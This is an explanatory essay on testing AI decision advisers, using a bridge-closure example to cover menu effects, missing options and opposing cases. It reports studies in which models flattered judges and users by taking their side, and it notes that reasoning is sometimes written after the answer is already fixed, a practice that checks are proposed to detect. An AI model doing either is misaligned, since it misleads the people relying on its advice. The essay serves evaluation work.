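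A new option can rightly change a person's choice even when they don't choose the new option. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, recount an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957). A diner offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then says the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak, because in the diner's experience only good restaurants serve those dishes, and the diner trusts only a good restaurant with steak. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives a similar case: someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

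In both cases the list carries information about the options on it. Sen also describes a guest who declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes what it means to take one, because the guest would no longer be taking the last apple from everyone else, but it gives the guest no new information about the apple itself.

A theorist can restore consistency by describing the options more fully, for instance by treating "take the last apple" and "take one of two apples" as different acts. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that this doesn't answer Sen's main argument, that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing the chooser's aims, values or norms. The same difficulty arose with Agamemnon, whose preferences looked consistent once every description counted as a new outcome.

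So a tester can't treat every reversal as a fault. If "demolish the bridge" appears on the list, an adviser may reasonably infer that the engineers have found something alarming, and someone who wants the bridge closed might add it to create that impression. In a fair test, the added option is clearly inferior and gives the adviser no new information.

### Tests of menu dependence in AI systems

For a model that returns probabilities, the principle becomes a claim about odds: the ratio of the probabilities of two options should not depend on what else is listed. Testers usually measure the change on a logarithmic scale, in units called nats:

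shift = ln(P′(close) ÷ P′(open)) − ln(P(close) ÷ P(open))

P′ is the probability after the new option is added. Suppose an adviser gives closure a probability of 60% and keeping open 40%. When a hopeless third option is added, the adviser gives it 4%, closure 66% and keeping open 30%. The odds of closure over keeping open have risen from 1.5 to 2.2, an increase of 0.38 nats in the log odds.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran this test on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls. Each question began with two possible labels for a short text, the correct one and its strongest wrong rival, and the researchers then added a third. These are the results for 1,000 customer questions to a bank:

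| Added option | Typical shift in odds, on close calls | Top choice changed, on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 nats | 5.6% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 nats | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 nats | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 nats | 14.7% |

Run-to-run noise in the same comparisons was about 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and repeating an identical question changed the top choice about 1% of the time. Adding an unrelated option moved the odds by more than this noise, even when that option received at most 0.1% of the probability. Such an option carries no information about the text, so Sen's defence doesn't apply. Unlike in the attraction effect, an option similar to the wrong label took probability away from that label. Accuracy barely changed. The practical risk is in comparing probabilities across lists, because a shift of 0.3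 nats can move a 70% probability down to 63% or up to 76%.

Strict independence would be a fault when the added option paraphrases an existing one. If an adviser is evenly split between closing a bridge and keeping it open, and "shut the bridge to traffic" is added to the list, fixed ratios give each of the three options a third. Closure then has two-thirds of the probability only because it appears twice. Jev mostly avoided this. Adding the paraphrase lowered the correct label's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas fixed ratios would have cut it to about 49%.

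Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds between the original portfolios didn't change and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, with 0.503 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.301 for GPT-4o. The models still ranked portfolios consistently in other tests, so the third portfolio mainly changed how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another, and would alter a choice only when two were nearly tied. All twelve models answered with a single token and no written reasoning, so the result may not hold for reasoning models.

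Removing an option can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. Removing the answer "not at all important" might raise a model's probability for "not very important" from 7% to 15%, even though few answers had gone to the removed option. This is less clearly a fault, because "not very important" is now the lowest answer on the scale and may mean something stronger.

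In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested Laya, an open model with the same kind of interface as Jev, on lists of 2 to 35 labels. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones. Independence failed again, because each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the correct label over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. The researchers also asked the model about each pair of labels separately and counted an item as correct if the correct label beat every rival. Accuracy by this measure was within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy on the full list, but in 22% to 38% of the model's mistakes on full lists, the correct label had won every pair.

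### What a longer list costs

Laya's accuracy fell as the list grew, roughly according to this formula, where K is the number of options and *c* was between 0.68 and 0.88:

ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)) = *a* − *c* × ln(K − 1)

With *c* at 0.75, a model that is right 97% of the time with two options would be right about 84% of the time with twelve. The formula predicted results well for up to 24 options but was off by 5 to 11 points on longer lists that mixed labels from five sets. The texts were synthetic, and another language model labelled them.

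Jev's accuracy, by contrast, was about 85% with two options and 86% with 64 options from the same subject. The results probably differ because Rajput and colleagues put the strongest rival on every list from the start, while Khan and colleagues added rivals in random order, so a longer list was more likely to include the one that the model would confuse with the right answer. They also found that the strength of the strongest rival predicted errors better than the number of rivals that beat the right label in one-to-one comparisons.

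Scoring each option separately avoids menu dependence but can reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, other options on the list had almost no influence on the scores. But picking the option with the highest score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking about the whole list.

These accuracy figures overstate the danger of adding options to a real decision. A classification test gives no credit for choosing the second-best label. But if the adviser picks a weight limit costing $2.2 million over one costing $2.1 million, the city loses $0.1 million, far less than it would lose if neither limit were on the list.

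## How to estimate which options are missing

Deciding when to stop searching for options requires an estimate of what the list still lacks. People estimate this poorly for lists they wrote themselves, because whatever keeps them from thinking of an option also keeps them from noticing that it is missing. Four outside checks are more reliable. A tester can delete a good option to see whether the adviser restores it, or present cases in which no listed option is acceptable. The tester can also compare the list with one that somebody else compiled, or use the overlap between lists to estimate how many options appear on none of them.

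### What people leave out

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied whether people notice gaps in a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that won't start, into branches. They varied the number of branches from four to eight, and a branch for "all other problems" covered whatever the rest omitted. People who saw a shortened diagram should therefore have added the missing branches' share of failures to "all other problems". They mostly didn't, and *Fault Trees* describes them as "quite insensitive" to the omissions. Splitting one branch into two also made its causes seem more important.

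Suppose engineers attribute 60% of a bridge's risk of collapse to overloading, 20% to corrosion, 15% to scour and 5% to all other causes. If a report leaves out scour, "all other causes" should rise to 20%. A reader who keeps it near 5% will think the report covers almost all of the risk, and will have no reason to consider piling rock around the foundations to prevent scour.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject adjusted more accurately for the missing branches, though still not fully. In another of its experiments, people who had to think of more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who thought of fewer. They found the longer task harder and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained, so running out of ideas is poor evidence that a list is complete.

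*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes experiments that counted missing options directly. University of Oklahoma students had unlimited time to suggest ways to ease the parking shortage on their campus. The researchers pooled the suggestions and had other people rate them on a scale that gave the best one 100 points. The pooled list contained 25 actions that scored above 45. The typical student suggested 11 actions, of which two or three scored that high. Nearly two-thirds of the students suggested a high-rise car park, an idea the student newspaper was covering at the time. Only 7% suggested the top-rated action, improving the trolley and bus services.

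In a follow-up, some students could earn up to a dollar for each good suggestion, and others earned 50 cents for any suggestion. They still produced only two or three good ones. When the researchers asked how many good ones they had missed, they typically guessed about three. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure because people have it without noticing.

The guesses don't even show who has missed many options and who has missed few. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students and 12 undergraduates how a foreign student with no money and no permission to work could get by. The graduates found 8.0 distinct actions on average and the undergraduates 4.9. Yet the typical graduate guessed that four reasonable actions were missing, and the typical undergraduate guessed five.

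The graduates had no special knowledge of the problem, but they did much better on a test of thinking up unusual uses for common objects. Earlier experiments found that car mechanics' lists of possible faults were nearly as incomplete as novices' lists. These groups were small and differed in other ways, but a city that wants a fuller list should probably look for people who produce many different ideas, as well as people who know about bridges.

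In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) studied important personal decisions in which the full set of options wasn't obvious. People identified less than half of their options, and the ones they missed were, on average, as good as the ones they identified. If people overlook half of their options regardless of quality, the best option is missing about half the time.

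People also forget some of what they want from a decision. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list their objectives in choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had already made. The students then read a prepared list of 28 objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them. On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly had listed 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and missed 7.6.

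Some of those 7.6 objectives may have mattered little, since ticking a box is easy. But when the students ranked their objectives, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their own list. From three such studies, the researchers conclude that forgotten objectives are almost as important as remembered ones. The first study suggests a larger difference in importance, because forgotten objectives made up 56% of those ticked but only 28% of the top five.

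People who forget an objective can miss an option that would serve it. For example, a city that overlooks ambulance journeys has no reason to think of keeping one lane open for emergency vehicles.

### Deleting a good option

The deletion test does to an adviser what Fischhoff and his colleagues did to people:

1. Collect past cases in which engineers agree on the best option.
2. Delete that option from the list, along with anything in the brief that hints at it.
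3. Give the adviser the shortened brief in a fresh session and ask for a recommendation.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which option is missing record every new option in the answer. Count the case as a success if one of them matches the deleted option or is at least as good.
5. Repeat the test with a sentence warning that the list may be incomplete.

The restoration rate is the number of successes divided by the number of cases. Suppose an adviser restores the missing option in 8 of 40 cases without the warning and in 28 of 40 with it. The adviser can think of most of the missing options but rarely looks for them unless warned, so the city could fix much of the problem by adding the warning to every prompt. If the warning raised the number of successes only from 8 to 10, the city would need another source of options. Kim and Jung's results on exam questions suggest that the warning can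 matter a great deal, since models picked far fewer wrong answers when told that the list might contain no valid option.

Some briefs should keep the best option on the list, to check whether an adviser has started to reject good options in favour of worse ones of its own.

A tester can delete only options that somebody has already thought of, and these tend to be easier to find than the rest. In the parking problem, most advisers would probably restore the high-rise car park, so deleting it would show little. Deleting the option of better trolley and bus services would be a harder test, because few students suggested it. Even with hard cases, the restoration rate probably overstates how often the adviser would find an option that nobody has proposed.

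### Cases with no acceptable option

An adviser should also notice when every option on the list fails a stated requirement. Keeping the bridge open has an expected cost of $4.0 million and closing it $5.0 million, so if the city rules out anything above $3 million, the adviser should reject both. Adding the weight limit to the list, at $2.2 million, creates a matching case in which the adviser should accept that option. The tester needs both versions because an adviser that rejected every list would pass a test containing only unacceptable options.

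*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. One problem in the test resembles assigning trainee doctors to hospitals when each side ranks the other. An assignment is stable if no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their assigned partners. When the rankings contain ties, stricter forms of stability are sometimes impossible. An algorithm can tell which cases have a solution, so the researchers knew the right answer each time.

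In one experiment, the models chose from four or five solutions, and some versions also offered "none of the above". No model picked "none of the above" when a valid solution was on the list. When no solution was valid, the models still picked it too rarely and tended to choose a solution that met a weaker form of the requirement. They chose such solutions more often when "none of the above" wasn't available. In the bridge example, the same mistake would be to recommend the $4.0 million plan because it comes closest to the limit.

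The error often went the other way when the models had to construct a solution themselves and could return an empty answer if none existed. These are the results for one strict form of stability, on the larger of two problem sizes:

| Model | Returned nothing when no solution existed (correct) | Gave no usable answer when a solution existed (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 40% |
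| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The 97% for gpt-oss-120b looks like near-perfect detection until one sees that it also gave no usable answer in 97% of the solvable cases. A better measure of detection is the difference between the two columns:

detection = share of lists rejected when no option is acceptable − share rejected when one is

By this measure, three of the models detected nothing. GPT-5.2 scored 17 points, but each percentage comes from 30 cases, so the difference is five cases and could be due to chance.

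Offering a way to reject the list can cause errors. In another task, the models read comparisons such as "A over B" and "B over C" and had to work out which of two items a person preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right every time when it answered freely, but only 33% of the time when it chose from a list that included "not enough information to decide", even though the comparisons settled the answer. A tester should therefore run the acceptable cases both with and without an explicit way to reject the list.

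The percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would handle the bridge, because all four models date from 2025 and checking a strict form of stability is much harder than checking whether a cost exceeds $3 million. But they show why a tester needs both columns.

### Comparing the list with an independent one

Gettys's pooled list is a model for this test. Several people write down options separately, then someone merges the duplicates and has each remaining option rated. The tester counts how many of the options rated good are on the adviser's list.

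Without a rule for merging similar suggestions, ten different weight limits would count as ten options. The Oklahoma researchers arranged suggestions in a tree with three levels. In the parking problem, encouraging other ways to travel is a broad strategy, promoting car sharing is one action within it, and cheaper permits for car sharers are a variation on that action. Engelmann and Gettys had two people look for duplicates independently, and merged two suggestions only when both people agreed the suggestions matched.

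The people who compile the reference list should work separately. In the parking problem, pairs who talked to each other did no better than one person alone, while two people who worked separately did better when their lists were combined. In another version, each student saw a partner's ideas on a computer as they came in. These pairs produced 41% more suggestions than people working separately, but about two-thirds of the extra suggestions only elaborated on the partner's ideas.

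Even one suggestion can narrow the range of options people think of. Gettys describes an experiment in which people guessed what kind of place had unusual smells, short visits and business hours. Those who first heard "bakery" tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those who first heard "dump" tended to suggest chemical plants. Asking for a place that fitted the facts "for another reason" almost removed this bias in the people who thought of one. The adviser and the people compiling the reference list therefore shouldn't see each other's lists.

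The number of matches doesn't measure how good the options are, so Gettys also added up their ratings. Suppose an adviser answers the parking problem with the high-rise car park (77.5 points), cheaper permits for car sharers (55) and a campaign to promote cycling (55). These total 187.5 points, and the best three actions on the pooled list total 237.5, so the adviser scores 79%. If the university will carry out only one action, only the best option on each list matters, and the adviser's is rated 22.5 points lower.

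An option may be missing from the adviser's list because the adviser overlooked it or because it considered and rejected it. The tester can find out which by showing the adviser the reference list afterwards, much as Bond and his colleagues showed students the prepared objectives. If the adviser now prefers the weight limit, it had probably overlooked that option. If it still prefers closure, the disagreement is about the value of the weight limit, and a longer list won't resolve it.

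The reference list will have gaps too. Gettys calls his list a lower bound because more people would have added more ideas. An adviser could name every option on the reference list and still miss a better one.

### Estimating the unseen from overlap

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. The same reasoning works for two lists of options:

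shared options ÷ second list = first list ÷ total

total = first list × second list ÷ shared options

Suppose a tester asks the adviser for good options in two fresh sessions. The first session gives 12, the second gives 10, and 8 appear in both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two sessions gave 14 different options, so one seems to be missing.

An expert who hasn't seen either list then writes down 10 good options, and only 5 of them are among the adviser's 14. The new estimate is 14 × 10 ÷ 5 = 28. The adviser and the expert have found 19 between them, so about nine are still missing. The first calculation made the list look nearly complete because the adviser's runs came from the same model and so agreed with each other.

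The estimate of 28 is also rough. If the tester decides that one of the five matches is a different option, the estimate rises to 35, and one more match lowers it to 23. Even if the method's assumptions hold, a 95% interval runs from about 20 to nearly 70. The city can use an estimate this imprecise to decide whether to keep looking, but not to determine how many options are left. The estimate also doesn't measure the options' value, so the tester should drop poor options before counting. The tester should also decide what counts as a match before seeing the lists.

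### Why runs of one model share gaps

Two separate runs of a model are statistically independent, since neither affects the other. The estimate still comes out too low, because the same options are likely to appear in both. Suppose there are 30 good options. Ten are obvious, and each has a 90% chance of appearing in any run. The other 20 are obscure, and each has a 5% chance.

Average length of a run: 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.05 = 10  
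Average number shared by two runs: 10 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.05² = 8.15  
Estimated total: 10 × 10 ÷ 8.15 ≈ 12

The estimate misses 18 of the 30. More generally, let *p* be the chance that one source lists a given option and *q* the chance that the other source does. Then, approximately:

estimate = true total ÷ (1 + cov(*p*, *q*) ÷ (mean *p* × mean *q*))

The covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is positive when both sources tend to list the same options, which lowers the estimate. Two runs of one model with the same prompt have the same chance of listing each option, so their covariance is positive unless every option is equally likely to appear. The covariance is zero when the options one source favours are unrelated to those the other favours, which is why it helps to use sources that are as different as possible.

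The covariance can also be negative, for example if the expert reads the adviser's list and tries to add to it. The two lists will then share very few options. With one shared option instead of five, the estimate would rise to 140. The expert therefore needs to work without seeing the list, and to write down the obvious options as well as the unusual ones.

Running the model many more times helps find options that are merely unlikely. Fifty runs would probably find most of the obscure options in the example. But an option with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each run would have only about a 5% chance of appearing at least once.

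Hosseini and colleagues gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Often the right answer was that the ranking doesn't settle the question. For example, someone who ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and salad fourth might prefer either pizza with salad or sushi with burgers. Each model recognised this in at most 20% of such cases and picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item in at least 80%. All four did so every time when that bundle held a single item and the other held several, sometimes about 20. On a set of 60 such questions, the two models whose temperature the researchers could change never gave the right answer at either 0 or 1. Repeating the question or asking another company's model would not reliably have produced the missing answer.

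The models differed much more when they read the sets of comparisons. For some pairs of items, the comparisons didn't settle the question, and the right answer was again that nobody could tell. With the largest set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave that answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it half the time, GPT-5.2 97% of the time and gpt-oss-120b every time. A tester using only Claude would have missed that answer, and adding GPT-5.2 would have supplied it. However, GPT-5.2 also often gave it when the comparisons did settle the question.

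A second model is therefore sometimes a useful independent source and sometimes hardly better than running the first model again. These were logic questions, so they don't show how similar two models' plans for a bridge would be. A tester can measure this similarity by dividing the number of shared options by the number of distinct options across the two lists. In the earlier example, the adviser's two runs overlapped by 8 ÷ 14, or 57%, while the adviser and the expert overlapped by 5 ÷ 19, or 26%. If a second model's list overlaps with the adviser's by about 57%, the tester should treat the two models as one source and look for a person to serve as an independent one.

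### Listing options one objective at a time

Once a test shows that good options are missing, the city needs a way to find them. One method is to take each objective in turn and ask what would achieve it, ignoring the others for the moment. For the bridge this might give:

- Prevent a collapse: strengthen the weakest parts, or close the bridge.
- Keep ambulance journeys short: reserve one lane for emergency vehicles.
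- Keep most traffic moving: set a weight limit.
- Avoid unnecessary spending: inspect the bridge before deciding.

In four studies, Siebert and Keeney tested ways of prompting people with objectives and found that this led people to create more and better options.

The method works only as well as the list of objectives, which is usually incomplete too. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several ways to help people list more objectives. People listed more without lowering the quality when they were given categories that objectives might fall into, such as safety or cost, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Sample objectives helped less. The researchers think people both consider too narrow a range of objectives and stop too soon within that range.

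The tester should combine lists made for different objectives into one list, then compare it with a list from another source. These lists share few options because their objectives differ, so entering them separately into the overlap formula would make the estimate too high.

These experiments tested people, and a language model may leave options out for other reasons. Naming an objective could still help, because a model that almost never suggests an option when asked "What should we do about the bridge?" may be much more likely to suggest it when asked about ambulances.

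The city can use the reference list to check whether asking for options by objective helps. For each of 40 bridges, it could ask the adviser for 20 options in a single request, then in a fresh session ask for four options for each of five objectives. Both methods produce 20 options, so neither benefits from a longer list. If the lists made from objectives contain more of the good reference options, asking by objective has helped this adviser.

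## What makes an opposing case the strongest, and how to check that it came first

Even a complete list of options can lead to a bad choice if nobody argues against the option the adviser favours. The opposing-case test is a search for the strongest argument against that option. It is hard to run because "strongest" has several meanings and an argument can appear before a recommendation without influencing it.

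### Four standards of strength

Suppose the adviser leans towards closing the bridge, and a tester wants the strongest case for keeping it open. The tester might be looking for any of these:

- Persuasiveness: the case most likely to win over a neutral judge.
- Endorsement: the case that people who want the bridge open would accept as their own.
- Evidential force: the case that should change a reasonable person's belief the most.
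- Soundness: a case with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them.

Which argument is strongest can depend on the standard used. A photograph of an ambulance stuck on the detour route may persuade a judge, although every busy road has traffic jams. Residents may prefer to say that the bridge has stood for ninety years, although many bridges stand for a long time before they fail. A log of normal readings from the bridge's strain gauges is dull, but it is real evidence that the bridge is safe. If the gauges turn out to be broken, the argument from the log was unsound, though reasonable to believe at the time. The argument against closing the bridge because some journeys would take longer is sound, but it adds nothing if the adviser has already taken detours into account.

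The city wants sound objections, but it often can't tell whether their premises are true until after it has to decide. Evidential force is a more practical target because people can judge it from what they know at the time. Testers may measure persuasiveness or endorsement instead because they are easier to measure.

### Cases that their holders would accept

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for endorsement in *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. On other subjects, he argued, the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, so someone who can't answer the opposing ones has no ground for preferring either opinion.

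Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, in their most plausible and persuasive form, and not only from their own teachers, who would add refutations. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. By his standard, an adviser that states an objection and dismisses it in the same sentence has not considered the opposing case properly.

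The economist Bryan Caplan turned a similar idea into a test on Econlib (2011), in response to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. In a Turing test, a machine passes if a judge who talks to it and to a person can't reliably tell which is which. In Caplan's "ideological Turing test", a person passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. He proposed joining a chat room with five liberals with social science doctorates. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians.

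Caplan added that the test should compare people in the same field, and that it works less well for highly idiosyncratic views. One of his readers pointed out that the result depends on who votes, since a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Another suspected that people with minority views have an advantage, because they hear the majority's views all the time. A language model may have a similar advantage on any widely debated question, because it was trained on text from every side. It could pass the test by imitating how supporters write, without finding their best argument.

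*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) describes the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin's attempt to argue as a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He partly blamed the design, because the readers already knew his real views and were wary. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric, which suggests that readers may judge style as well as argument.

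### How far an objection should move a belief

Evidential force has an exact measure, the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is if one plan is better with how probable it is if the other plan is better. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds of plan A = old odds of plan A × P(evidence if A is better) ÷ P(evidence if the rival is better)

Plan A is to close the bridge, and the rival is to keep it open. The adviser believes with probability 0.7 that closing it is better, so the odds are 7 to 3 in favor of closing.

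The photograph of the ambulance is about equally likely to exist whichever plan is better, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 7 to 3 and the belief stays at 0.7, however upsetting the picture is.

Now take the log of strain readings. Suppose the readings would be normal 80% of the time if keeping the bridge open is better, and 20% of the time if closure is better. The log then favours the rival by 4 to 1:

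new odds = 7/3 × 20/80 = 7/12  
new belief = 7 ÷ (7 + 12) ≈ 0.37

Any objection that favours the rival by more than 7 to 3 would bring the belief below 0.5. If the city wants the plan that is more likely to be better, such an objection should change its decision. A weaker objection that favours the rival by 1.5 to 1 should lower the belief to 0.61 but not change the decision.

*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) presents a Bayesian theory in which the strength of an argument depends on its content as well as its form. The paper applies this theory to arguments that textbooks class as fallacies, such as arguing from ignorance. An example is the argument that a bridge has no serious cracks because inspectors found none. If the inspectors would find 90% of serious cracks and never report a false one, they are 10 times as likely to find nothing when the bridge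 has no serious crack as when it has one. If they would find only 10% of serious cracks, they are just 1.1 times as likely to, so the same argument is much weaker.

Several objections together need more care than one, because they may rest on the same evidence. Two independent objections that each favour the rival by 4 to 1 combine to 16 to 1 and lower the belief from 0.7 to about 0.13. But if the second is an engineer's letter that relies entirely on the same strain readings as the first, the belief stays at 0.37. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence*, which extends David Schum's work on evidence in court, covers the more complicated patterns that arise when many items bear on one question.

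Some objections concern costs instead of probabilities. In the earlier cost table, the weight limit came to $2.2 million and keeping the bridge open to $4.0 million. It is true that the limit needs $0.3 million of cameras, but that objection leaves it well ahead, whereas an extra $2 million in hauliers' costs would reverse the order. The strongest objection is the one that does most to close the gap between the favoured option and its best rival.

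### Whether believers argue better

Mill wanted to hear from believers because they "do their very utmost" for their opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether language models also argue better for positions they believe. They put 300 questions on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and counted each model's most common answer over five runs as its belief. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when they were paraphrased. The models then debated in pairs, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner.

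All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own belief. GPT-5 then compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

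It seems odd that the better arguments won less often. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own belief may resemble lying, which takes people more effort and can produce more elaborate accounts, but they doubt that this carries over to AI systems. The judge's own leanings offer a simpler explanation. When both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku's verdicts on a question favoured the same position about 85% of the time, largely regardless of who argued for it. If the debaters and the judge share many beliefs, a model that argues for its own belief is often arguing for a position the judge already favours.

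The study had no human judges and no correct answers to check against, so it can't show which arguments were stronger. But it suggests that an adviser can write a good case against its own view, and that the number of debates won is a poor measure of a case's quality. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. A city official who wants an honest opposing case should therefore avoid revealing which plan they prefer.

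### Separating content from presentation

An argument may persuade because it makes a better point or because it makes the same point more skilfully. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two using 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, then models with various reasoning settings acted as 20 judges and decided who should win.

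A legal judge has to be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if the merits alone had decided the cases. But in the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials, depending on the judge.

To find out why, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The summary should have helped the weaker advocates catch up if the stronger ones were winning by finding better points. Their advantage shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had a model argue against itself and gave only one side the summary. That side won 51% to 68% of the time across all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though only one result was significant on its own.

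Content therefore made some difference, but apparently a small one. The experiment may understate its effect, because a capable advocate could have thought of the lawyers' points without help. Most judges also responded more to the quality of the advocate in American cases, where models probably know the law best, than in Irish ones, which is weak evidence that content matters.

The judges' decisions were also influenced by things that had little to do with the quality of the arguments. Between 11% and 58% of decisions flipped when the order of the parties and their arguments was swapped. All four Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, while both versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. An adviser could therefore sway a Qwen judge by splitting one objection to closure into three.

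### Measuring the strength of an adviser's objections

A blind comparison tests an adviser's objections against those of experts. The tester asks engineers and the adviser to object to the same plans, then rewrites all the objections to the same format and length. Other engineers, who don't know who wrote which, see them in pairs and choose the objection that should do more to change the decision. If they choose the adviser's half the time, its objections are about as strong as the experts'.

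Expert judges can disagree, however. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates choose the more persuasive of two arguments in 180 pairs. They agreed on 100, about 10 more than chance would predict. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. A tester needs several engineers to judge each pair and should report how often they agree. If they agree no more often than chance would predict, a 50% win rate may only mean that they were guessing.

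Measuring how often an adviser finds a known decisive objection comes closer to testing for evidential force. The tester collects past plans that the city dropped because of one objection, and has engineers confirm that the city was right to drop them. The tester removes the objection from each file but keeps the facts that support it, then asks the adviser for the three strongest objections to the plan. An adviser that finds the decisive one in 24 of 40 files has a recall rate of 60%. The limit of three matters because an adviser that listed fifty objections would often include the right one without recognising its importance. Famous cases are unsuitable because the model's training data may include their outcomes.

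Caplan's design tests whether people who hold a view would endorse the adviser's case for it. The tester mixes the adviser's case for keeping the bridge open with five written by residents who want it open, and asks other such residents to pick the one that isn't genuine. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, so the adviser passes if the residents do no better. Somin's experience showed that the test has to be blind. It is most useful when the dispute is about values, because residents know what matters to them but may know less about technical questions such as metal fatigue.

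### When an earlier objection is only decoration

The city can have one session write the opposing case, then save it before asking another session to recommend an option. This proves that the case existed first, but the adviser may still have ignored it.

The same problem arises inside a single answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model has effectively determined it before writing any of its chain of thought (the reasoning that comes before an answer). An adviser could write two paragraphs about ambulance journeys and then recommend the closure it would have recommended anyway. Three checks can help to detect this.

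Comparing the answer before and after the argument is the simplest. The tester runs each case many times with the opposing case and many times without it, and compares how often the adviser recommends each option. How the tester presents the argument can matter a great deal. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side. In one version the argument came in a new prompt. In the other it followed the judge's own first answer in the same conversation. These are the shares of trials in which the decision changed:

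| Judge | New prompt | After its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, higher reasoning setting | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher reasoning setting | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |

The Claude models gave way far more often when their earlier answer was in the conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A new prompt therefore better measures the effect of the argument itself. If officials will object in the middle of a conversation, the tester should also run the test that way.

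The second check is to cut the written reasoning short. The tester stops the model just before the objection appears and makes it answer at once, then does the same just after the objection. If the adviser recommends closure in 96% of runs before the objection and 95% after it, the objection had no visible effect. A drop from 96% to 40% would show that the objection had an effect. The tester needs to see the full reasoning and restart the model from the middle of it, which many commercial services don't allow.

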